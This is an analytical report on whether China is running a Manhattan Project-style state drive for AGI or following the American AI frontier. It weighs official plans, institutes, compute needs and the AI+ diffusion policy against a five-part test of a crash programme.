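# Is China running a Manhattan Project for AI, or following the frontier while it builds its own chips?

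## What a Manhattan Project and a fast follower would look like

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. The American companies are ahead, and several say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Some analysts believe that the Chinese government is directing a national drive for AGI, while others believe it mainly wants to use AI in the economy while Chinese companies keep up with American ones.

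The argument became prominent in Washington in November 2024. Congress had created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urged lawmakers, as its top recommendation, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Under the proposal, the executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and one of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was also racing towards AGI.

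Critics answered that the report gave no evidence of such a race in its 793 pages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, two AI governance researchers, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they saw no sign of a Manhattan-type investment and that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. This dispute affects the case for an American race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind that case, one of which is that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

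People use "Manhattan Project" loosely. When Axios (2025) asked commissioner Michael Kuiken what the AGI project would involve, he spoke of contracts with AI companies and brought up the Apollo moon programme. If government contracts with private firms were enough, China and almost every other large economy would have dozens of Manhattan Projects. The original Manhattan Project provides a stricter standard.

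### The original project

In January 1942 President Franklin D. Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an atomic bomb, after scientists had warned that Germany might be building one. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the project, with General Leslie Groves as its manager. The project had a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington state. The Army paid for both fuels because nobody knew which would be easier to produce.

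The first estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost was about $148 million. By the end of 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its peak year the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of American output. Nearly three quarters of the money went into building plants. China's output in 2024 was about 135 trillion yuan, according to official statistics, so 0.4% of it would be about 540 billion yuan, or roughly $75 billion, in one year.

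The Manhattan Project's workforce also resembled that of a heavy industry. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found 125,310 people on the payroll at the peak in mid-1944. Because turnover was high, about 485,000 people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists were, never had more than a couple of thousand. The Veterans Breakfast Club, a veterans' organisation, gives an estimate that the project was using more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943.

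Groves could move quickly because few people were in a position to object. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that he knew money would come as long as the White House backed him, and that many workers learned what they had been making only from the radio reports on Hiroshima. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress who asked questions. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about.

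### A five-part test

A Manhattan-style crash programme is a state effort with one defined goal, one command, public money on a national scale, pooled talent and materials, and secrecy. The table shows what each of these features would mean for AI in China.

| Part of the test | What would meet it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| One defined goal | An order to build AGI, exact enough that officials could tell when the work was done | A plan with many aims for AI, or a passing mention of "general AI" |
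| One command | An office that can set the labs' research plans and overrule ministries | A commission that coordinates bodies with their own budgets |
| Public money on a national scale | State spending on frontier models worth tenths of a percent of output | Subsidies to firms that pay most of their own costs |
| Pooled talent and materials | Researchers and chips that the state takes from rival firms for joint work | Firms that bid against each other for both |
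| Secrecy | Hidden sites and budgets, and scientists who stop publishing | Labs that release their models and methods |

The goal and the command deserve the most weight, because China spends public money on many technologies and spending alone is weak evidence of a Manhattan Project. The wording of the goal needs care, because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean merely general-purpose AI.

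Secrecy is the weakest part of the test. At its peak, the Apollo programme took 2.2% of federal spending, a larger share than the Manhattan Project did at its own peak, and it ran in full public view. Secrecy also makes the test harder to apply, since outsiders may struggle to tell a well-hidden programme from no programme at all. *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper (Luong 2026), reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. That would be odd for a secret project, but a second, hidden effort could exist alongside the public one. Such an effort would have to be small or very well protected. Even the Manhattan Project, which Aftergood (2014) credits with pioneering or refining the compartments and "black" budgets of later secret programmes, led to more than 1,500 leak investigations.

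A single command over AI development would probably be easiest to detect in the supply of computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that Washington could centralise AGI development by using emergency production powers to take up so much computing capacity that no private company could train a leading model. Whether American law would allow this is contested. Beijing has fewer legal obstacles, but it would also have to direct the chips to one user, and other users would notice the shortage.

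Private labs can race to AGI with their own money, without a state crash programme. A state can also run a crash programme for something other than AGI, such as the machines that make chips.

### What a fast follower does

A fast follower lets others pay to develop a technology first, then reproduces and improves it soon after. China's solar panel industry is a good example. Bell Labs in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and for decades the main advances came from American, Japanese, German and Australian laboratories. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained at one of the Australian laboratories, founded the panel maker Suntech in Wuxi, China, in 2001. Chinese firms went on to dominate world production.

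*Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) describes the same pattern in batteries, electric vehicles, smartphones and commercial drones, where returnees from overseas and local entrepreneurs built on ideas and components from elsewhere. Chinese successes cluster near the two ends of a technology's development, invention and mass production. The slow work in between, turning a laboratory result into a product, has been the hard part. A firm can skip much of that work by starting from a proven foreign product.

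If China is following the frontier in AI, its models should match American ones after a fairly steady delay, at lower cost and with methods that American labs have already shown to work. Investment would favour cheaper models and wider use. Evidence against this description would include Chinese labs repeatedly reaching new abilities first, or spending on the American scale to test unproven ideas.

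A lab that wants to lead but cannot get enough chips will look like a follower, so the delay alone is not evidence of what a lab intends. A country can also use a crash programme to follow, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. It knew a bomb could be built and had stolen American designs, but by estimates that Wellerstein cites it still used about 600,000 people. Because "crash programme" describes how a country organises the work and "fast follower" describes its position relative to the leader, China could be either, both or neither, and the answer may differ between models and chips.

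### China's own precedent

China has run a programme that meets the test. Mao Zedong decided in the mid-1950s to build nuclear weapons, and the work on bombs, missiles and satellites later became known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The Soviet Union helped at first, but in 1959 it decided to stop assisting the nuclear work, and more than 1,400 Soviet advisers and technicians eventually left China. Senior officials argued in 1961 and 1962 over whether to continue. The Party settled the matter by setting up a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to oversee all the work. China exploded an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and put a satellite in orbit in 1970.

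Cheung (2025), in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, calls this crash development and stresses how selective it was. China was poor and could afford only a few projects, so nearly all the major funding went to those that mattered most for national security. Cheung also draws a contrast that bears on AI, between most Chinese science of the period, which copied foreign designs, and weapons research, which had to be original because the scientists could not get foreign technology or know-how.

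*Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* (Jiang, 2025), published in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes how industrial ministries, the Academy, universities, defence institutes and local bodies worked as five "front armies" on the bombs and the nuclear submarine. Jiang admires the programme and draws lessons from it for advanced weapons and other fields today.

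Official policy invokes the same history. The new whole-nation system (新型举国体制) is the Party's name for mobilising ministries, institutes and firms behind a strategic technology, and it has been prominent since a Party meeting in 2019. Scholars differ on how much it resembles the Cold War original. Cheung thinks the leadership of Chinese science has come "almost full circle" to its centralised Cold War form, and counts two dozen central-level consortia, led by state-owned companies, in fields from industrial software to computing networks. Groenewegen-Lau found no public shortlist of top priorities. Other researchers had identified around 50 priority technologies, which is too many to concentrate effort on.

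Both can be right, since a leadership can centralise decisions and still spread its resources thinly. Groenewegen-Lau compares the approach to China's Olympic programme, in which the state sets the contest, leaves the daily training to trusted partners and backs the winners. For industry, export sales take the place of medals. Even in space, where the state has a clear mission, Burke's *Space Sector is Test Bed for New Whole-of-Nation System* describes tighter Party leadership combined with a larger role for the market. The "whole-of-nation" label alone is therefore poor evidence of a Manhattan Project, since a ministry can attach it to almost anything.

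### Who decides what in China

The Politburo, some two dozen Communist Party leaders under Xi Jinping, sets broad priorities. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns them into policy, including the August 2025 AI+ plan to spread AI through the economy.

Since March 2023 the Party has also had a Central Science and Technology Commission. According to the Asia Society, it makes and coordinates decisions on science policy, and its tasks include building the national innovation system. The South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party to take science and tech reins* presented it at the time as part of a plan to counter American attempts to contain Chinese technology. The commission is the closest modern counterpart to Zhou's, but it is responsible for all of science and technology rather than for delivering a handful of weapons and a satellite.

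Below these bodies, several ministries share the work. The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and large infrastructure. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing, chips and software. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research, and the 2023 reform made it a supporting agency for the Party commission. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, controls what AI services may show the public. Provinces and cities have their own money and ambitions. They set up industrial zones, invest in companies and pay for pilot projects, and they sometimes protect local firms against competitors from elsewhere in China.

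The models come mostly from companies. Alibaba is a large internet group, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are younger, smaller labs. Huawei, a private telecoms company with close ties to the state, designs China's best-known AI chips, and the partly state-owned SMIC manufactures advanced chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* places Huawei and SMIC among the "national strategic scientific and technological forces", together with state companies and national laboratories, and classes other private firms as "social resources". On paper, then, the state has closer ties to its leading chip companies than to an ordinary private AI lab.

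### Models, chips and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Developers first train it on text. The model predicts the next fragment of a word, and software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to make a better prediction more likely next time. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it further on tasks such as mathematics and programming, rewarding it for answers that prove correct.

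All this takes compute, the computing power used to train and run models. A common rule of thumb for the first stage is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments

For each fragment of text, a model in training needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model that uses 500 billion parameters on each of 33 trillion fragments therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations. An American order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of that size. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip that year, performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second in practice. Ten thousand H100s would need about 290 days to complete the training run, and 100,000 would need about 29. By 2030, developers could be training models with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to forecasts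 that Hastings-Woodhouse cites.

Older chips can do the same arithmetic, but a lab needs more of them, along with more electricity and cabling, and the chips spend more time waiting for data from one another. The best chips have smaller circuits, which do more work for each unit of power, and sit beside very fast memory. Making them at scale depends on EUV lithography, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML has so far sold the machines. American and allied export controls limit which chips and chipmaking equipment Chinese buyers may obtain. Besides training, labs need compute for the experiments that come before a big run and to answer customers' questions, so a country short of chips has to choose between research and use.

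### Four accounts

In one account, Beijing has made general AI a state goal and is directing institutes, money and companies towards it. In a second, Beijing wants AI used across the economy and is content for its labs to follow the American frontier. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. In a third, China has a crash programme, but in chipmaking, where it is trying to build its own EUV machines. In a fourth, rival companies and provinces set the pace, and Beijing steers only some of what they do.

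These accounts conflict less than their advocates sometimes suggest. A government could run a crash programme for chips, push AI into factories and leave the models to private firms, all at the same time. The USCC's own focus is now wider than AGI. The AI chapter in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is about a Chinese bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights". The sharpest disagreement is between the first account and the other three, over whether anyone in Beijing has ordered the building of AGI and has the power to see that order carried out.

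## The case that Beijing has made general AI a state goal

Analysts who believe Beijing has adopted AGI as a goal rely mainly on official documents. The fullest statement of their case is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published that October. Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, argues that AGI is a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning and that the Party has been moving towards it since 2017, at first without stating it as a goal.

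### One project with two halves

Johnson thinks the Party's AI strategy has two "inseparable" pillars, breakthroughs at the frontier and diffusion through the economy. Chinese AI policy is largely about putting AI to use in factories, hospitals and government offices, and Johnson thinks the many analysts who conclude from this that Beijing cares little about AGI are mistaken. In this account, diffusion brings growth, revenue for AI companies and public support for the Party. Frontier research could give China general AI that no foreign government can withhold and that the Party can shape to its own rules. Because each pillar supports the other, Johnson sees no reason for Chinese planners to choose between them.

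In this scheme, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and competitions, and sets standards for testing, safety and ethics. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products on a large scale. Johnson claims that ordinary planning, as the Party centralises it, is now directed towards AGI. Johnson does not allege a crash programme, and rejects the idea that China's pursuit of AGI is a "quixotic moonshot".

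Diffusion might also help the research directly. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the wide use of AI in Wuhan, a large inland city, helps China towards general AI through contact with real-world problems. That contact would matter most if general intelligence has to come from machines that act in the world, as some Chinese researchers believe, rather than from ever larger language models.

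The two-pillar argument is hard to test because almost any AI spending seems to confirm it. If warehouse robots are half of an AGI project, then a subsidy for them is evidence of one. But a government that only wanted higher productivity would also fund both halves, because useful products need good models. The case therefore depends on evidence about AGI in particular.

### What the leadership has put on paper

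Six national texts and statements carry most of the argument. The term 通用人工智能 appears in three of them.

| Date | Source | Wording closest to an AGI goal | Has the term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council, New Generation AI Development Plan | Research on "data-driven" general AI models and theories | Yes, once |
| October 2018 | Xi Jinping, Politburo study session | "Transformative, disruptive breakthroughs" in AI | No |
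| Spring 2023 | Politburo | Develop general AI and build an "innovation ecosystem" for it | Yes |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping, Politburo study session | "Seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI | No |
| August 2025 | State Council, AI+ plan | A "revolutionary leap in productive forces" | No |
| March 2026 | National People's Congress, 15th Five-Year Plan | "Explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" | Yes, once |

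The State Council's 2017 plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. It also called for the industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by the first date, 400 billion by the second and 1 trillion by the third. General AI appears at the end of the entry on big data, in a box listing eight areas of basic theory. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) uses "common" rather than "general" in that entry, which it translates as "data-driven common AI data models and theories".

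Johnson also cites a passage about AI with "strong generalization capabilities", which is weak evidence because generalisation in machine learning usually means coping with examples that were not in the training data. Even a program that only recognises faces needs to do this. A passage that Johnson does not quote supports the argument better. In it, the State Council wanted the learning and reflection of hybrid human-machine systems to "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", although this was one research aim among dozens.

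Xi discussed AI with the Politburo in October 2018 and urged scientists to enter the field's "uncharted zones". His call for disruptive breakthroughs in "theory, methods, tools, and systems" repeats one of the 2017 plan's principles almost word for word. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI but believes the speech presupposed the ambition to build it. A simpler reading is that Xi was endorsing the whole 2017 plan, including its industrial targets.

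The Politburo used the term "general AI" in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Johnson's article omits this, though it is the clearest statement from the top leadership. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, traces what officials did next. Within a couple of months, People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, ran an article explaining the term as AI for many tasks rather than one specialised task. The industry ministry then made general AI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025. Even if all the chips were Nvidia H100s, one such centre would need nearly eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

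Johnson reads Xi's April 2025 session on AI, which followed the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as something within reach. Kyle Chan of Brookings disagrees, pointing out in an essay reproduced on the website Personal Learnings that Xi did not mention AGI at the session and that the AI+ plan does not refer to it directly. The idea was certainly available to the leadership. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the field was passing from "weak" to "strong" AI, an older name for something like AGI.

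Xi's most ambitious statements about AI don't use the term AGI, which appears instead in short phrases that express little ambition. Johnson connects the two by assuming that Xi's calls for frontier breakthroughs were about AGI all along. They may have been, but Xi could also have used the same words to mean that he wants China to lead in every kind of AI.

### Institutes and city programmes

The institutions are better evidence than the speeches. In 2020 Beijing's city government and Party committee supported the creation of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with backing from the science and education ministries and with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Its founding director is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Johnson, the institute's task is basic research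 towards "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is what AGI means in English.

In May 2023 the city followed with measures to promote general AI. It planned to pool computing power from several cloud providers, open up training datasets, pay for research on the algorithms behind large models and build platforms for testing general AI. It also wanted to explore "new paths" to general AI through robots and systems that imitate the brain. The measures also cover uses in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Johnson calls them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable.

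Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission announced its own general AI programme in April 2025. It named five fields: embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines), AI for science, spatial intelligence, group intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson notes that the timing overlapped with Xi's Politburo session, but the city published its notice a few days before state media reported the session, so it was not responding to Xi's published remarks. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had opened a centre for general AI software in 2024.

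Other places used the label more loosely. Ulanqab, a data-centre hub in Inner Mongolia, held a "general artificial intelligence" contest in December 2023 that drew more than 120 companies. The contest came with a new centre for integrating general AI with industry. Anhui province co-hosted a similar contest days later. Both contests were about applying AI, and the organisers seem to have meant little more by "general AI" than large language models and their business uses.

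Public money is going to researchers who want to build AGI, and the central government backs some of this funding. But robots and brain-inspired systems feature heavily in the Beijing and Shanghai programmes, while China's leading large models come from companies. Officials may simply be funding several alternatives in case one works.

### Twelve characters in the five-year plan

The best textual evidence for Johnson's case came five months after the article. In March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which covers 2026 to 2030. Its section on models and algorithms encourages work on multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence. The same sentence ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general artificial intelligence").

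*What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, called it the first since the Politburo's mention in 2023. Taken literally, Trivium's claim is wrong, because the Chinese characters for AGI also appear in the 2017 plan. But there they described a kind of model for theorists to study, whereas the 2026 plan, which has much more authority, uses them for something China might develop.

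The new clause also closely resembles a phrase in the city of Beijing's 2023 measures, 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("explore new paths to general AI"). This fits Johnson's claim that cities try out policies on general AI before the centre adopts them.

#### "General" or "general-purpose"

English speakers disagree about what the clause refers to. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at CSET, gave one side in an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*. They say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found 通用人工智能 and "AGI" used interchangeably. Chinese authors often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as "AGI", which his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in the early 2000s.

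Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, disagrees in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. She translates the term as "general-purpose" AI, which describes how many uses a system has rather than how closely it matches human intelligence. AI Safety in China accepts either translation and warns that the Chinese term may not have the same associations as the English one.

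Hannas and Chang have shown what 通用人工智能 can mean, and probably what it means to most AI researchers. Their evidence is less decisive for a planning document, since the officials who draft one may use a scientific term more loosely. In the next sentence, the planners call for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) to develop alongside models for particular industries, so 通用 there plainly means the opposite of "specialised". But China already has general-purpose models, and if 通用人工智能 meant only those, there would be no path left to explore. The term most likely means AI much more general than today's, without implying any particular human standard.

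The plan has a second passage with a firmer verb, although Costigan writes that the clause is as close as the plan gets to mentioning AGI. In a box on frontier science, the planners intend to "build" a brain-inspired general intelligence system (构建类脑通用智能系统). A search for the usual term misses it because the phrase lacks the word "artificial". It comes at the end of an entry on brain science, after new treatments for brain diseases, and has no date or budget. The entry on AI in the same box covers chips, software, model architectures, algorithms and safety, but not general AI.

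#### What "explore" commits anyone to

Trivium reads the verb "explore" as a hedge, suggesting that Beijing doubts whether making current models larger is the only route to more general AI, and perhaps that it does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. AI Safety in China finds no near-term timetable in the wording and no confidence in any single approach. Translation can hide this caution. Euclera's English version of the *15th Five Year Plan* says "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese has no word for "actively".

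The plan also uses the verb "explore" for computing facilities outside China and for spring and autumn school holidays. Where the planners want a definite result, they tend to give a number, such as 500,000 new base stations for advanced 5G or 85% self-sufficiency in key seeds. They ask only for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably need.

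The clause on general AI is a small part of what the plan says about AI. AI+ has its own chapter and a box with six headings. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, while AI Safety in China counts 30. AI is also missing from the list of technologies, headed by chips, for which the planners promise "extraordinary measures". Costigan adds that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, did not mention AGI.

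#### Whether a short clause can move money

A few words in a five-year plan can have large effects. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant complained that the planners had given AGI "less than half a sentence" in a 140-page document. When a commenter objected that the term had been in Chinese plans since 2017, the original poster answered that the priorities in a five-year plan usually influence the promotion criteria for provincial leaders. The clause would therefore commit resources in a way that the 2017 plan had not. AI Safety in China likewise notes that these plans shape budgets and officials' incentives for years.

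Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, explains in the DigiChina forum how wording of this kind influences companies. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when state bodies compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Companies that follow the plan can then undercut those that do not, without anyone having to order them to build a particular model.

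The rewards in Sun's examples depend on things an official can check, such as whether a chip is Chinese. It is much harder to check whether a province has explored a path to general AI. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), an AI plan from July, gives an early indication of what local leaders will pursue. Its headline targets for 2030 are an AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan and adoption rates above 90% for new AI devices and agents. This is only one city, and a province with strong laboratories might choose different targets.

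Johnson forecast that Beijing would soon set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capabilities and the use of agents. Chongqing's adoption target fits the forecast about agents, but the national plan's AI chapters contain no numerical targets for computing power or model capabilities.

### How the account fares on the five-part test

The account comes closest to meeting the first part of the test, a defined goal. General AI is in the five-year plan, the Politburo has endorsed its development, and at least one ministry-backed institute exists to pursue it. It is fair to call AGI one of the Chinese state's research aims, but it does not yet meet the test's definition of a goal, because nobody has said what would count as reaching it or by when.

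There is little evidence of a single command. The bodies on Johnson's list answer to a city government, a Shanghai commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Johnson names no office that directs them all. The obvious candidate would be the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, has said that China will not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition", according to ChinaTalk. His statement could be diplomacy, as ChinaTalk's believer replies. The five-year plan is stronger evidence against a single command, because it would give companies that lead state research projects more control over technical methods, partners and spending.

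Johnson cites no budget for AGI. ChinaTalk's sceptic estimates that China's earlier AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million, spread across dozens of small research projects. A programme on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost China about 250 times as much in its peak year alone.

Beijing's measures pool computing power from several clouds, and the national plan extends a computing network across the country. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium writes in the DigiChina forum that the network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. This helps many users share scarce chips rather than reserving them for one user. Johnson does not show the state moving researchers from rival companies into a joint laboratory.

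As for secrecy, the leaders of Chinese AI labs reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. That may change, since Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on advanced models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little evidence of a Chinese AGI drive from the top, also admitted to having no view into the defence sector, according to a LessWrong post, *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. A secret military programme could exist, but Johnson's case rests on public documents and civilian institutes, which provide no evidence of one.

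## The case that Beijing wants AI in use, not a race to AGI

Other analysts read the same policies and conclude that Beijing wants AI in as many factories, homes and government offices as possible, and is not racing to AGI. They draw very different lessons from this.

Kristy Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one. The two writers are unsure whether the top leaders even see AGI as desirable. In their account, the leadership wants AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. They argue that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example of the race rhetoric. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration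 in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a more competitive China, whose companies are racing to make models cheaper to run, to get people to adopt them, and to build them into cars, phones and robots. Chan (2026) made nearly the same argument to Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to transform the economy but do not organise their plans around AGI.

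Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh want Washington to use the opportunity to cooperate with China on AI risks. Hawks can agree that Beijing wants AI in use rather than a race to AGI, and be alarmed by that. The Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) warns that China is competing to spread its technology cheaply and efficiently rather than to have the best, and that the United States could lose that competition.

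*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in American Affairs, makes the boldest version of the argument. It suggests that Beijing sincerely expects the lasting benefits of AI to come from diffusion and applications, and may be right, whereas Americans tend to assume that China is settling for less than the frontier. But the essay also describes a central government that is indulging several approaches and has not yet decided on one, which weakens the claim that it has chosen diffusion over AGI.

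### What the AI+ plan asks for

The main evidence for this account is the AI+ plan of August 2025. The State Council (2025) addressed it to every provincial government and central ministry and asked them to bring AI into six fields.

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, quicker routes from laboratory to product |
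| Industry | AI in design, testing and production, smart farm machinery, AI-driven crop breeding |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars, robots and wearables, and assistants for everyday services |
| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, help with elder care, "emotional comfort" |
| Governance | AI in city management, public tenders, disaster warning and public security |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

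The plan calls for adoption of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it doesn't specify what total these percentages are based on. It also calls for the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035, with no numerical target attached, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

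The State Council's percentages apply to devices and agents, although American Affairs reports them as rates of AI integration across the six fields. The devices include phones, computers, cars and home appliances, so China could get a long way towards 90% simply as people replace their old phones, without much change in how its factories work. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Arcesati treats the percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

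The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates the work, while regions and ministries adapt it to their own conditions. Several have issued their own plans. CSET's translation *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) covers AI in energy, and CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* covers schools and universities. For manufacturing, the industry ministry and other agencies set numerical targets in January 2026. American Affairs lists three to five general-purpose models at work in factories by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial agents and 500 demonstration projects. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* adds 1,000 benchmark companies and two or three "ecosystem-dominating" ones with global influence.

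The AI+ plan has no budget, no target for computing power or model ability, and no laboratory or project in charge of reaching the frontier. It does not mention AGI. American Affairs notes that the plan does not mention the United States or competition either, although it came out soon after the White House's AI plan.

The plan does include some frontier research. The State Council wants new model architectures, breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and researchers who explore AI's "uncharted territories". These lines lend some support to Matthew Johnson's view that diffusion and frontier research are two halves of one strategy. But they appear in a section on "basic support capabilities", alongside data, standards and training, after 17 numbered tasks on putting AI to use or sharing it abroad.

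The approach is also older than the current excitement about AGI. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI plus policy* traces the format to the 2015 "Internet Plus" policy, which listed AI as its eleventh item. For restaurants, Internet Plus meant delivery apps such as Meituan and Ele.me, which gave customers a new way to get the same food.

### How the Five-Year Plan extends it

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 continues AI+ to 2030 and adds ways to pay for it. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina forum, lists government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power and lower computing costs for smaller firms. The planners also want national sites for testing AI applications, high-quality datasets for particular industries, and arrangements to share investors' risks.

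These measures address specific weaknesses. Ben Murphy of CSET explains in the same forum that Chinese scientific breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes more often than American ones do, and that companies often fail to adopt them. The planners therefore want companies to have more say in research and better access to the results. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium points to the planners' support for public cloud services, which let companies rent AI without owning chips.

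Triolo thinks AI has become the "organizing logic" of China's industrial transformation. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the business magazine Caixin, Chen (2026) finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese models are doing. Both impressions make sense if the planners are enthusiastic mainly about applications. Apart from the short clause on exploring paths to general AI, their most ambitious language is often about using AI, as in the call to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications" that American Affairs quotes.

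### Why adoption might matter more than being first

The economic argument starts from the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, says such technologies keep improving, have many uses, and depend on further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Electricity raised productivity only after factories had reorganised around it. *American Affairs* describes the general-purpose view as perhaps the most influential view of AI in China. It cites the Taiwanese entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, who predicted in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that, after a breakthrough, an "army of tinkerers" would matter more than a few elite researchers.

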